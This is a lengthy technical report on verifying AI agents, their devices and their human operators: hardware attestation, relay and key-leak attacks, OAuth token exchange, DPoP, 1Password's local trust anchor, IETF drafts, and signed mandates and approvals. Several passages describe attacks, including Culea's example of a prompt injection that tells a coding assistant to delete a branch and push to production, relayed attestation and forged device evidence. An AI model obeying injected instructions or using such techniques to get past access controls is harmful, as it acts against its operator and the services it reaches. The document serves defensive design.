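In a relay attack, the evidence is new but comes from the wrong machine. For example, a thief with the developer's password connects from another PC. When the verifier sends a nonce, the PC forwards it to a clean company laptop that the thief can also reach, then returns that laptop's quote, which has a valid signature and the correct nonce.

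The defence, called channel binding, is to tie the evidence to the connection. In the procedure that Fedorkow and colleagues describe, the TPM holds an identity key as well as the attestation key. The device uses the identity key to set up the encrypted connection, so the verifier knows which machine is at the other end. Certificates for both keys carry the same serial number and come from the same manufacturer. The thief's connection ends at one machine and the quote comes from another, so the serial numbers don't match. The attestation key signs only quotes that the TPM has built. The identity key must be separate because it will sign any number the verifier offers, so an attacker could use it to sign a made-up quote.

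Channel binding has an important limit for agents. If the thief has malware on the company laptop and sends the whole session through it, every check can pass even though the thief controls the laptop, because both keys are in the right place and the database is connected to the company's device.

### What TPMs, Apple devices and Android phones can prove

| Claim | TPM in a Windows or Linux laptop | Apple Managed Device Attestation | Android key attestation |
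|---|---|---|---|
| The key lives in hardware | Yes, backed by the TPM's manufacturer | Yes, in the Secure Enclave | Yes, if the chain leads to Google's root and contains no revoked key |
| This is a known device | Yes, if the company has a record of the TPM's key or serial number | Yes, by serial number, except on personal devices under User Enrollment | Usually not, though some managed phones can include a serial number |
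| It started known software | Yes, in detail, if the verifier has good reference values | Yes, as version numbers and security settings | Yes, as a summary of the phone's start-up state |
| It is healthy now | No | No | No |

Apple's version depends on the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside its chips, and covers Macs only if they have Apple silicon and macOS 14 or later. Apple's *Attestation process security* describes what amounts to a passport model with Apple as the verifier. The Secure Enclave signs the hashes from start-up, identifiers for the main circuit board and a nonce, which Apple calls a freshness code. The Mac sends Apple this signed data instead of a long log. Apple's servers trace the signature to the device's manufacturing record, and they issue no certificate if they find no record or if the hardware identifiers don't match it. They then compare the software hashes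 with Apple's own build records, and include an official version number in the certificate only if the hashes match.

The company gets a short list of facts and doesn't have to maintain reference values. For a Mac, Apple includes the secure boot setting, whether system file protection is on, and whether the Mac allows third-party kernel extensions. But the company has to accept Apple's judgement of Apple's own products. A TPM lets a company do its own checking, which is more flexible but a lot more work.

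Android attestation matters when an agent runs on a phone or the developer uses one to approve a request. An app asks the phone for a key and gets a chain of certificates describing the key. According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, if the chain leads to Google's root certificate and contains no revoked keys, the key is in hardware that Google believes to be secure. Google doesn't promise this for other roots. Old phones can produce a similar-looking chain signed with a key published in Android's source code, so anyone can forge that kind of chain.

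Services can get this check wrong. An attacker can add a certificate to a genuine chain that falsely describes a software key, so Android Developers warns services to trust only the description nearest the root. Google also began moving newer phones to a new root in February 2026, and those phones were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. A service that missed the change would reject the best-protected phones and still accept older ones.

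### Device certificates through ACME

Running a full attestation for every database query would be slow, so a company can run it once and give the laptop a certificate to use afterwards. The Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) is the protocol that many websites use to get and renew certificates. Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension*, adapt it for devices:

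1. The laptop creates a key pair in its security chip and asks the company's certificate authority for a certificate, giving its serial number.
2. The authority replies with a random token.
3. The laptop gets an attestation that covers the token, the serial number and the new public key.
4. The authority checks that it trusts whoever signed the attestation, that the token is the one it sent, and that the serial number and public key match the request.
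5. It issues the certificate. The laptop can now prove which device it is by signing with the private key.

If an attacker relays the token to a different laptop, the resulting certificate is for a key inside that laptop, so the attacker can't use the certificate on their own machine. Some formats also cover a fingerprint of the key for the account that requested the certificate. Formats that cover only the token show that the attestation is new but don't tie it to an account, as Weeks and colleagues explain. Apple describes its format as covering only the token.

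Formats also differ in how well they protect the key. A TPM maker can promise that a key won't leave the chip, while some systems rely on the operating system to guard it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes numbered assurance levels so that services don't have to learn these differences vendor by vendor.

The extension was still a draft in August 2026. A January version, *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* (Weeks, Mallaya and Rajala, 2026), named Android, ChromeOS, TPMs and Apple devices as sources of attestations. Its list of checks left out comparing the serial number with the one in the request. Without that comparison, a genuine laptop could get a certificate in another laptop's name. Careful implementers would probably have made the check anyway, but the omission is a good reason to ask which draft a product follows.

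The August draft lets the authority offer attestation alongside another test, and passing either one is enough. This makes sense during a gradual rollout, when a company with a mix of old and new machines wants to see how many of its laptops can attest. But until the company removes the alternative, an attacker will choose whichever test is easier.

### Attestation before an agent gets credentials

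On 23 March, the vendors Keycard and Smallstep (2026) announced a joint product for agents that is built on this protocol. Keycard controls what agents may do and issues their credentials, and Smallstep issues the device certificates. This account comes from the two firms, which give no figures on how well the product stops attacks.

Livingstone, Keycard's chief executive, describes the sequence in *Bringing Verified Device Identity to Agents with Smallstep*. The developer starts the agent through a Keycard command, and the laptop uses a key in its chip to get a short-lived certificate. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, Keycard evaluates the user, the agent, the task and the machine, and issues a short-lived credential for that task alone. The hardware key signs the agent's requests. If the agent publishes a file containing the credential by mistake, a thief who finds it can't use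 it, because the thief's machine can't produce the signatures. Such leaks are a realistic worry, and Ganesan cites a count of 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025.

This works only at services that check the signatures. Livingstone limits the claim to services that are built with Keycard or support this kind of proof. If the database accepts an ordinary password, anyone who copies that password can use it until it expires.

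The vendors' accounts also differ on the order of events. TechSpective, which interviewed both chief executives, reports that the machine must pass attestation before the agent's session gets any credentials. Smallstep's product page puts issuing a token before proving the device's identity. The order matters little if the token is useless without the device's key, but if the token is a bearer secret, an unverified machine could obtain and use it.

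An attacker can use a hardware-bound credential remotely, through malware on the device that holds it. Apple describes very strong protection against extracting keys from the Secure Enclave, even when the main processor is compromised, but malware doesn't need to extract a key if it can make the chip use it. Smallstep's chief executive, Mike Malone, therefore overstates the protection when he suggests, in the same interview, that hardware-bound credentials force an attacker to be physically present on a specific device.

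In late March, Livingstone was still offering early access while the firms developed the integration with selected partners. Companies can also build the device verification themselves with *attezt* (2026), an open-source set of tools listed on pkg.go.dev. It gets hardware-backed certificates for Linux machines through the same ACME challenge and checks the machines against an inventory.

### Device posture

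Many companies rely more on device posture, the reported security state of a machine, than on attestation. A posture report might cover disk encryption, updates, the screen lock and whether malware protection is running. A management program on the machine usually collects these facts and sends them to a company server every few hours, so an access decision may depend on a report that is several hours old.

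The management program gets most of its information from the operating system. Malware with administrator rights can falsify that information, or replace the program with one that always reports the device as secure. So the report is most reliable for machines whose owners have only been careless, such as by putting off an update, and least reliable for machines that an attacker controls.

Attestation can back up part of a device's report. On a Mac, Apple can sign the operating system version and the secure boot setting, but its list of attested properties doesn't include disk encryption or malware protection. The signed facts may also be old, because Apple allows a management service only one new attestation of this kind per device every seven days, and otherwise the device returns a saved copy. Apple suggests requesting attestation again after an update, and occasionally at random, to catch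 a compromised device that is hiding a change.

A missing attestation is hard to interpret. The network may have failed, or Apple's servers may have declined to attest a tampered device, and the only evidence of the cause comes from the device itself. Suppose a company has 2,000 laptops. Two have tampered operating systems and fail attestation, and 1% of the rest fail in the same week because of network trouble. About 22 laptops fail, and only one in 11 is compromised. It therefore makes sense to lower a device's trust score after a failure and investigate, as Apple suggests, before wiping anything.

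A posture check can also assess the wrong machine. Smallstep, which sells a product to address this problem, points out that neither a posture check nor a record that a device is managed necessarily proves which device is making the request. A thief using a developer's copied session on another computer can get access if the login system checks the developer's laptop instead and finds it healthy.

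### Leaked keys and attacks on the hardware

Attestation is reliable only if the keys that sign it stay secret. Manufacturers install these keys in older Android phones at the factory, and some have leaked. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) attributes the leaks to manufacturers' mistakes and to flaws in the protected part of the phone's hardware. Anyone with a leaked key can falsely attest that a software key is stored in hardware, or that a modified phone started unmodified Android. Neither claim can be trusted until Google revokes the leaked key. According to Android Developers, this typically happens within several days of the leak's discovery but can take longer, partly because a revocation may affect many honest owners.

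Attackers have also learned to relay attestation requests from one phone to another. Some of the phones that answer hold a leaked key, which stays hidden from the people who compile revocation lists. Others have a start-up flaw that lets modified software pass as genuine. The key may really be in hardware, but in somebody else's phone, so a relay undermines the known-device and known-software claims.

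In response, Google is replacing permanent attestation keys installed at the factory with private keys that the phone generates itself and that never leave it. The phone receives short-lived certificates for these keys over the network. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only this method, and Google can revoke a key for a single phone. Older phones with factory keys remain in use. Guardsquare, which sells protection for apps, says the new method limits relay attacks but doesn't end them, because phones with start-up flaws can still answer attestation requests for other phones.

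Servers have a similar problem with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Cloud providers use these environments to isolate customers' work. In October 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on them, including WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, using inexpensive hardware placed between a server's processor and its memory. Some of the researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel systems. With such a key, an attacker could sign evidence for an environment with no protection, so neither the hardware-key claim nor the known-software claim would hold. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind.

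These attacks require access to a server, though not necessarily the victim's, because a key from the attacker's own machine may be enough. It therefore helps to know which device signed the evidence and where it is located. Birkholz and colleagues had already noted that an owner might trust devices on its own premises but not identical ones that belong to others. Fedorkow and colleagues also warn that if someone moves a stolen TPM into a counterfeit device, the counterfeit may become indistinguishable from the original. This would undermine the known-device claim, and the known-software claim as well if the counterfeit sends the TPM false measurements.

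None of this research bears much on present health, because the attestations never proved it in the first place.

### An attested laptop with malware on it

Suppose the developer's laptop passes attestation at nine. At ten, the coding agent installs a software package to help test the invoice page, and the package contains malware. Ganesan describes a real case from 2025 in which malicious versions of Nx, a development tool, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and used AI tools already installed there to search for secrets.

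At eleven the database requests a new attestation. The key is still in hardware, the laptop still belongs to the company, and it started with approved software. The malware arrived after start-up and runs with the developer's ordinary permissions, so the start-up measurements haven't changed. Measuring every program as it launches would be of limited help, because developers compile new programs all day and nobody has reference values for them.

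Attestation still limits the attack. The malware can steal passwords from files, but it can't copy the hardware key. The attacker has to work through this laptop while it is switched on, and loses access when the company blocks the laptop's certificate.

### A clean personal laptop

A freelancer's laptop may be in better condition than the developer's. It can show that a key is stored in its chip, and perhaps that it started a current operating system. But it fails the known-device claim because it isn't in the company's inventory. A missing record isn't evidence of malware, so a company that rejects the laptop as "insecure" is confusing the known-device claim with a claim about the laptop's condition.

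A company can recognise an employee's own device without learning its serial number. Apple's User Enrollment lets the company manage part of the device, and for privacy Apple leaves the serial number and hardware identifier out of the attestation but keeps the software versions. Apple explains that the device uses the same attested key for as long as it stays enrolled, so the company can recognise it later. A public website that wanted similar proof from every visitor would face much stronger objections, like those to Web Environment Integrity, a browser attestation proposal that Google dropped in 2023.

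### A virtual machine

Careful developers often run a coding agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the laptop's own files. The laptop's TPM can show that the laptop started approved software, including the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), but its start-up measurements don't cover what the developer later loaded inside the virtual machine.

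The virtual machine can have its own TPM, but this is normally software provided by the hypervisor. It can produce a correct quote with a correct nonce, but the claim that its key is held in hardware may be false. Whoever controls the laptop may be able to copy the whole virtual machine, including its keys, and run both copies. The known-device claim then fails too, since two machines can use the same identity. Fedorkow and colleagues leave virtualisation out of their procedure, but they sketch how it would work. The host would check the hypervisor, which would maintain a further chain of trust into the virtual machine.

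In a data centre, a processor with a trusted execution environment can sign evidence about the virtual machine directly, so the customer doesn't have to trust the host's operating system or hypervisor. For an agent in the cloud, this evidence is much better than what an ordinary virtual TPM provides, as long as nobody untrustworthy has physical access to the server or to another server whose keys the verifier would accept.

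## Tying a running agent to its device and operator

Suppose the developer has logged in with a passkey and the company laptop has passed attestation. Two programs on the laptop then request a database credential from the broker. One is the coding agent, and the other is malware that arrived an hour ago in a software package and was written to steal the customer table for sale. Both run under the developer's user account, so both requests come from the right laptop during the developer's session. The broker has good evidence about the person and the device, but it can't distinguish the agent's request from the malware's.

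Operating systems are fairly good at protecting one user's files from another user. They do much less to separate one user's programs from each other, so a malicious program may be able to read any password or token that the same user's agent keeps in a file or in memory. Unlike a cloud server with a trusted execution environment, an ordinary laptop has no chip that can attest to a single running program.

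*Delegated authority, running locally* (Culea, 2026) gives the fullest public answer to this problem, a reference architecture that combines existing and emerging standards without adding a new protocol. Culea writes for 1Password, which sells password and access management software and would benefit if companies adopted the design. Culea calls the design "aspirational" and does not claim that anyone, including 1Password, has shipped all of it.

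### A trust anchor on the laptop

The design relies on a trust anchor, a separate application that holds keys and vouches for the agent. For 1Password, the anchor is its own app, which the user has already installed and trusts with passwords. The anchor's private key stays in the laptop's security chip. The agent has no long-lived key for malware to steal.

When the user installs the anchor, it registers its public key with an authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens. On a managed device, the company's device management system backs the registration, which gives the server fairly good evidence of which laptop holds the key. On a personal device, the registration relies on the user's login session, so someone who has stolen that session might be able to register a different laptop. The server records the type of enrolment. It gives narrower permissions to enrolments that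 relied on a login session and asks them for step-up checks more often.

After that, the anchor checks the agent each time it asks for an identity:

1. The agent contacts the anchor through a channel inside the laptop.
2. The anchor asks the operating system who signed the calling program. macOS and Windows both have built-in ways to check this.
3. If the program is an agent that the anchor expects, the anchor issues an identity credential, signed with its hardware key, that lasts ten minutes or less.
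4. The authorisation server later checks that signature against the public key from enrolment.

The agent's name in the credential follows the format of SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software. The name includes the agent's publisher, its type and a label for this copy. The anchor takes the publisher's name from the code signature, so a program can't simply claim to come from a well-known vendor.

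The server trusts the anchor because of the enrolment, and the anchor relies on what the operating system reports about the agent, so the server never examines the agent itself.

### What a code signature shows

A code signature is a software publisher's digital signature over a program's files. If it is valid, the program came from that publisher and nobody has changed the files since they were signed. The malicious program in the example fails a check for the agent vendor's signature because its author doesn't have the vendor's signing key. Checking signatures is therefore better than treating every program under the developer's account alike.

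Culea accepts that it is weaker than hardware-backed proof, even on a managed laptop. The operating system does the checking, so malware that controls it can falsify the result. Device attestation helps only a little, because it can't rule out an attack after the laptop started.

Agents that run as scripts are also hard to identify. Many developer tools run through an interpreter, a general-purpose program that carries out instructions from a separate file. If the anchor checks only the interpreter's signature, it cannot distinguish the agent from any other script that uses that interpreter. A vendor can avoid this by shipping the agent as one signed program. Culea names a checking method for macOS and one for Windows but none for Linux, which many developers use.

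A code signature can't show whether the agent is following the developer's instructions. An agent that has read a prompt injection still has its vendor's valid signature. Otsuka and colleagues point out more generally that an identity for running software shows that a trusted process is making the request, but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

### Two names in one token

The server now has evidence about the program, but it also needs to link the program to the developer. Culea's design does this with an extension of OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar service, for example, read someone's flight bookings without their airline password. The extension lets a program exchange its tokens for a new one.

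*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two results of exchanging one token for another. In impersonation, the agent gets a token that names only the developer, so the database can't distinguish the agent from the developer. In delegation, the token names the developer in its subject field (*sub*) and the agent in its actor field (*act*).

A request must include a subject token, which represents the developer. The actor token, which represents the agent, is optional, and without it only impersonation is possible. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have logs in which every action appears to be the developer's. Even when the request includes both tokens, the server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. The developer's token can also list who may act for them, which gives the server a reason to reject an agent that isn't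 listed.

The standard doesn't require the new token to have fewer permissions than the old one. Culea adds that requirement:

*S*(agent) ⊂ *S*(developer)

Here *S* is a set of permissions, and the symbol means that the agent's set must be strictly smaller than the developer's. But if the developer has 200 permissions, a token with 199 of them satisfies the rule. The rule stops the agent from doing anything that the developer couldn't, but somebody still has to work out which permissions the invoice task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes research systems that pick permissions by matching them to the meaning of the task, a choice that may depend on an AI model. Cryptography can stop anyone from widening the permissions later, but it can't ensure that they were chosen well.

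An agent can also easily request more access than it needs by accident. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several permissions at several services covers every combination of them. Suppose the agent needs to read the production database and delete rows from a test database. If it requests both permissions at both databases together, it is asking for four rights, including the right to delete rows from production. Making a separate request for each database avoids this.

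### One query, from login to database

Culea's worked example is a coding assistant that opens a pull request, a proposal to change shared code. The same steps would apply to the agent investigating slow invoices:

1. The developer gives the agent the task and logs in with a passkey. The company's login system returns a login token, which goes to the agent. Culea gives no lifetime for this token.
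2. The agent asks the anchor for an identity credential. The anchor checks the agent's code signature and, for sensitive identities, may ask the developer to approve. The credential lasts **ten minutes or less**.
3. The agent sends both to the authorisation server and asks to read the invoices table. The server checks them against the company's rules and returns a delegated token, which lasts **about 15 minutes**.
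4. Before running the query, the agent declares what it intends to do and with which tool. The server checks this too, and returns a transaction token for that one call. It lasts **about 60 seconds**.
5. The broker in front of the database checks the delegated token and the transaction token, lets the query through, and logs the ID numbers of both.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat for every tool call. The AI model never receives the delegated token or the transaction token, because a separate component called a gateway attaches them to requests. The model sends the gateway a requested action and gets back a cleaned-up result, so an injected instruction can't make it print a token into a public file. The gateway can run beside the agent or as a service elsewhere. Running it elsewhere is slower but should keep these tokens out of reach of other programs on the laptop.

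An agent could exchange a 10-minute identity credential just before it expires for a delegated token that lasts another 15 minutes. One code-signature check can then support access for up to 25 minutes, unless the server sets an earlier limit. Jones and colleagues say a new token's expiry may take account of the old one's, but the standard doesn't require this.

OAuth normally handles long tasks with refresh tokens, which a program can keep and trade for new access tokens. Culea rules these out for agents on laptops because they are long-lived and easy to steal. A two-hour task therefore needs at least eight delegated tokens, and the server needs a valid login token from the developer each time it issues one. The developer must either keep logging in to renew a 15-minute login token or use one that lasts two hours, which again gives the agent a long-lived secret.

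Another reason to protect the login token is that exchanging it doesn't normally cancel it, and it may carry more of the developer's permissions than the token the agent receives in return. If the database accepts the login token directly, malware can steal it and use it instead of the agent's token. The company can prevent this by issuing login tokens that only the authorisation server accepts, as in one of Jones and colleagues' examples.

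Culea also describes a prompt injection in which an assistant preparing a pull request reads a hidden instruction to delete a branch of the code and push changes to production. The service rejects those actions because the assistant has no transaction token for them. But the agent's side declares the intention behind each transaction token, and a misled agent could declare a new one. The server then has to refuse it, which is easy here because the delegated token covers only pull requests in one repository. The narrow permission probably provides most of the protection. An injected instruction to read a particular customer's invoices would fall within the invoice agent's permission to read the table. Culea acknowledges that checking the transaction token proves what the agent declared but can't show that the action serves the user's real goal.

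### Stolen tokens and DPoP

Culea says that another program running under the developer's account can still read a valid token from memory. The design limits the damage mainly by making tokens expire quickly. In Culea's sequence, the delegated token is a bearer secret, so a thief can use it from another country. The thief also needs a transaction token, but can get one as the agent does, by presenting the delegated token, for up to 15 minutes unless the server also checks who is asking. The logs would then attribute the thief's actions to the developer and the agent.

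Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the standard that binds a token to a key and requires a new signature with each request, would make this much harder, but Culea's design doesn't include it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) explain in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that the program creates the key pair itself and signs its first request for a token, so the authorisation server knows which key to bind. Each later signature, called a proof, covers the request type, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.

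If *K* is the public key that verifies the proof and *H* is a hash function, two of the service's checks are

*H*(*K*) = the fingerprint in the token

*H*(token) = the hash in the proof

A thief who has only the token can't produce a proof that passes both checks. A proof made with a new key pair has the wrong fingerprint, and an old proof has the wrong time and a number the service may have already seen.

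Malware that can get signatures from the agent's key can also get proofs with future timestamps and send them to the thief along with the token. A service can block these proofs by requiring each one to include a recent random number from the server. Fett and colleagues see no feasible defence at this level against malicious code that keeps working through the genuine program.

A proof also doesn't cover the body of a request. If the agent sends its query to the broker in the body, the proof would be the same whether the query is for one invoice or the entire table. The service relies on the encrypted connection to stop anyone from changing the query in transit.

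If the agent keeps the key in ordinary memory, malware that copies the token can copy the key too. In 1Password's design, the obvious place for the key would be the anchor, which already uses the security chip and checks the programs that call it. The agent would then have to call the anchor for every request it makes.

### Stopping an agent

If the developer sees the agent doing something strange and presses "stop", the authorisation server can refuse new tokens at once. Culea's design notifies other services through the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a standard for reporting changes in someone's access, but this may take longer. If a notice doesn't arrive, a delegated token can keep working until it expires.

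With token exchange, cancelling the developer's login token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that the server issued in exchange for it. Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation. A company that builds its own system should test whether cancellation reaches the issued tokens before relying on it, because an agent can copy a lot of data in the minutes before a token expires.

### What 1Password has shipped

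1Password has released part of the design as 1Password for Claude, which works with Anthropic's assistant running on the user's own machine. The 1Password app is the trust anchor and checks the code signature of the program that connects to it. The user approves each request and chooses what to share, and the agent doesn't receive the sensitive values. Access is short-lived, and the product logs each grant.

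When Culea wrote in July, the released product did not yet include standard SPIFFE names, token exchange with subject and actor fields, transaction tokens or notices that cancel access. So most of the released protection works on the laptop. The product does not yet give a database or website a token that names both the developer and the agent, which the service would need to make its own access decision.

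### Authenticated delegation

Academic work had proposed a similar link a year and a half earlier. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has given it the necessary permissions. They use three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** comes from an ordinary login and identifies the person.
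- **The agent's ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **The delegation token** refers to both of the others and sets out what the agent may do and until when. The user signs it.

In token exchange, the authorisation server attests to the delegation. The main difference here is that the user signs the delegation token, so a database that receives it can check that the user's own key approved it.

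The description of the agent can help the service too. South and colleagues give the example of a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and sends it a record that includes a video, but the agent can only read text. The agent adds a note that it didn't use all the information, the physician overlooks it, and the diagnosis may be wrong. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have asked for a human to review the video.

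The proposal does much less to identify the device. The agent's owner controls its keys, and a vendor may register the agent automatically when the user creates it. The three tokens don't show which laptop the agent is on or which program is using the tokens. If malware copies the tokens and the agent's keys, a service that checks everything correctly will still accept the malware as the agent.

A later proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), allows evidence about the device but does not require it. It recommends that agents log in with keys instead of shared secrets, "potentially combined with attestation evidence". It does require each step in a chain of delegation to grant no more permissions than the delegator has, a limit that token exchange leaves optional.

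### The IETF drafts

The most prominent standards effort is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), from six companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, combine existing standards, as Culea does. They treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software. Each agent gets one unique identifier and a credential to prove the identifier is its own. The resulting access token identifies both the agent and the user it acts for.

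To link an agent to its operator, the draft recommends that the user log in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey, and approve the access on the authorisation server's page. If the agent later asks "May I continue?" in its own window, clicking "yes" doesn't count as authorisation. The agent has to turn that click into an approval the server can verify, for instance through a message to the user's phone. This is sensible, because otherwise the service would have to trust the agent's report that somebody clicked.

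The draft leaves almost all decisions about verifying the device to the company. It lists hardware evidence, software measurements and several other signals that a company might check before issuing a credential, but it doesn't require any particular one. Hardware protection for keys is also optional. A company could therefore follow the draft while having excellent evidence about its cloud servers and very little about its laptops.

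Kasselman and colleagues help show one weakness of the 1Password design. SPIFFE has several credential formats, and some bind the credential to a key. Culea chose one that doesn't, so a thief who copies the identity credential can use it to pose as the agent until it expires. A short-lived key for each credential would fit Culea's rule against long-lived agent keys, though malware might steal that key too.

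The draft is still far from a finished standard. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records support for the work and a complaint from Yaron Sheffer that it read like a "shopping list of standards". The draft's editors suggested at that meeting that device management systems could assess end users' machines, which is roughly what 1Password's stronger form of enrolment relies on. In July, according to IETF minutes, several people supported adopting the draft and one objected that it conflated definitions. Another participant doubted that every agent is a workload, and asked whether the term fits something that has only an ID and a shared secret, which is the case for many agents on laptops.

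The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft from Kasselman and colleagues, and by 9 September a version under the group's name had replaced it. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which can still change a great deal.

Other people are trying to add the missing device evidence. In June, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed seven related drafts that the group had not adopted, three with attestation in their titles. One would send attestation evidence with each web request. At the July meeting, a participant objected that the evidence must be tied to the session, the same concern that relay attacks raise. The presenter replied that each request contains a unique nonce, but a nonce alone doesn't stop a relay. Another participant warned that combining platform evidence with keys is very complex.

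For agents in the cloud, the company that hosts the agent can vouch for it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft from Anthropic, applies the same framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement identifying the agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. A service can decide once to trust the platform's signing keys for a given customer. This avoids the problem of a shared user account on a laptop, because the platform starts the agents and can keep track of them. However, the service learns nothing about the laptop the operator used to send the instructions.

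### Naming the agent, and the agents it starts

There is no agreed field for the agent's name. Culea puts it in the actor field, while Kasselman and colleagues put it in *client_id*. If a company registers its coding assistant once for all its developers, *client_id* may identify the product but not the copy on a particular laptop. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent delegation relationships. Under this draft, *client_id* would identify the registered software, the subject field the person who gave permission, and the actor field whoever is using that permission. The April version was one person's draft, due to expire on 1 November.

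Identifying the agent behind a request is harder when one agent starts another. Suppose the coding agent hands the slow query to a second agent, a database specialist, which asks for access on the developer's behalf. If the two share credentials, the specialist's requests appear to the broker to come from the coding agent. With token exchange, the specialist can have its own token that names it in the actor field and lists the coding agent inside that field as an earlier actor.

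But Jones and colleagues tell services to treat earlier actors as information only and ignore them when making access decisions. A service following the standard can record that a request passed through an agent the company distrusts, but it can't refuse the request for that reason. Services also have no common way to check that the list of actors is complete. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six ways to preserve and check such a chain that disclose different amounts of information. Their June draft expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it.

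## Limits and approvals signed by the human

A delegated token can identify both the developer and the coding agent without recording anything the developer agreed to. In 1Password's design, for example, a login is the only thing the developer always has to supply.

Standing authority is what the company already lets the developer do, such as reading the invoices table, changing its indexes and deleting rows. It exists whether or not an agent is running. A mandate is a statement the developer signs to limit an agent to part of that authority, such as reading invoices until six o'clock. An approval covers one exact action, such as adding a particular index to a particular table.

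A login is evidence only of standing authority. The developer's passkey signs a random number, the website's address and a few flags. None of this identifies an agent, a table or a query, and the agent may not have chosen its queries yet. The service applies all of the account's permissions.

The same passkey can sign a mandate or an approval if the random number is replaced with a hash:

- Login: challenge = a random number
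- Mandate: challenge = *H*(text of the mandate)
- Approval: challenge = *H*(record of the action)

Because the signature covers the hash, nobody can reuse the signature for a different mandate or action. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* uses this method, which works with existing passkey hardware.

Online shopping already has a specification with both kinds of signature. Google has donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a "Human Present" mode, in which the shopper sees the finished order and approves it. In "Human Not Present" mode, the shopper signs constraints, and the agent then signs the order with its own key. The merchant checks that the order fits the constraints. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says these can include a budget and the allowed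 payment methods.

Neither a mandate nor an approval should give the agent more authority than the developer has. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a payment protocol from their company, ChainIT, and state the rule as "Approval cannot cure a lack of authority." If the developer may not delete customer records, approving the agent's request to delete them should change nothing. An approval also leaves the agent's limits as they were for the next request. In symbols, a service should allow an action *a* only if

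*a* ∈ *S*(developer) ∩ *M*(agent)

where *S* is the developer's standing authority and *M* is what the mandate permits. If *a* also needs approval, the request must include a valid approval of *a*.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's design, published in November 2026, combines mandates and approvals with evidence about the device. Its central part is the authenticator, a program that runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox, holds keys in secure hardware, and signs the agent's requests. Another program, the runtime, starts the agent and controls its network connections. Ganesan treats the agent and everything it starts as untrusted.

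The design is meant to resist four attackers:

- someone who controls text that the agent reads, and can therefore steer it
- malicious code running on the same machine with the same user privileges as the agent
- someone who runs servers that the agent might contact, and who can record and replay what it sends them
- someone who controls the software image of a cloud machine that the agent runs on, but not the hardware

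Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator or kernel privileges on the developer's machine, physical attacks on secure hardware, a compromised company login system, and a human who knowingly approves something harmful. The administrator exclusion is probably the most important in practice, because many developers have administrator rights on their own laptops, and malware that obtains those rights can defeat the authenticator's check on which program is requesting a signature.

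The authenticator creates a separate key for each agent at each service, so a key for the code host does not work at the package registry. The runtime takes the service's address from the live encrypted connection, which protects the agent from a fake registry as a passkey protects a person from a fake login page. The agent can still misuse the real registry, so the mandate has to limit what it may do there. The authenticator also has one key for its own identity and another for signing its log. The developer's passkey stays on the developer's own device.

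Services also need to know how well the hardware or software protects the agent's key. Ganesan converts each vendor's evidence into one of four assurance levels, which are separate from NIST's levels for people and logins:

| Level | Protection for the agent's key |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Software only |
| AL1 | The platform's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud workload identity |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM or Secure Enclave, on a machine whose other software is not isolated |
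| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code, with a measured runtime |

A laptop can typically reach AL2, even if it is infected.

The mandate identifies the agent's key by its fingerprint. It names the authenticator and the minimum assurance level, and lists the services the agent may use and what it may do at each. It specifies which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may pass work to another agent, and when the mandate expires. At registration, the developer reads a plain-language version and signs it with a passkey. The service stores the agent's public key as a separate credential, so it can cancel the agent's access without locking the developer out. An agent that passes on work can give the next agent only a subset of its own mandate, and can't lower the minimum assurance level.

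When the agent wants to act, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record of the request. The record has a flag called *mb* to indicate that the agent is within its mandate, and one called *ha* to indicate that a human approved this action. Since software can set a flag with no human involved, a request with *ha* set also carries the developer's passkey signature over the record's hash. The service then checks, in this order, that:

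1. The agent's credential exists and nobody has revoked it.
2. The service name and address in the record are its own.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter has gone up since the last request. If it hasn't, someone may have cloned the key, and the service revokes the credential.
6. The mandate's hash matches the registered mandate, which hasn't expired.
7. The mandate permits the action.
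8. The assurance level satisfies both the mandate and the service's own policy.
9. A valid human approval of this exact record is attached, if the action needs one.

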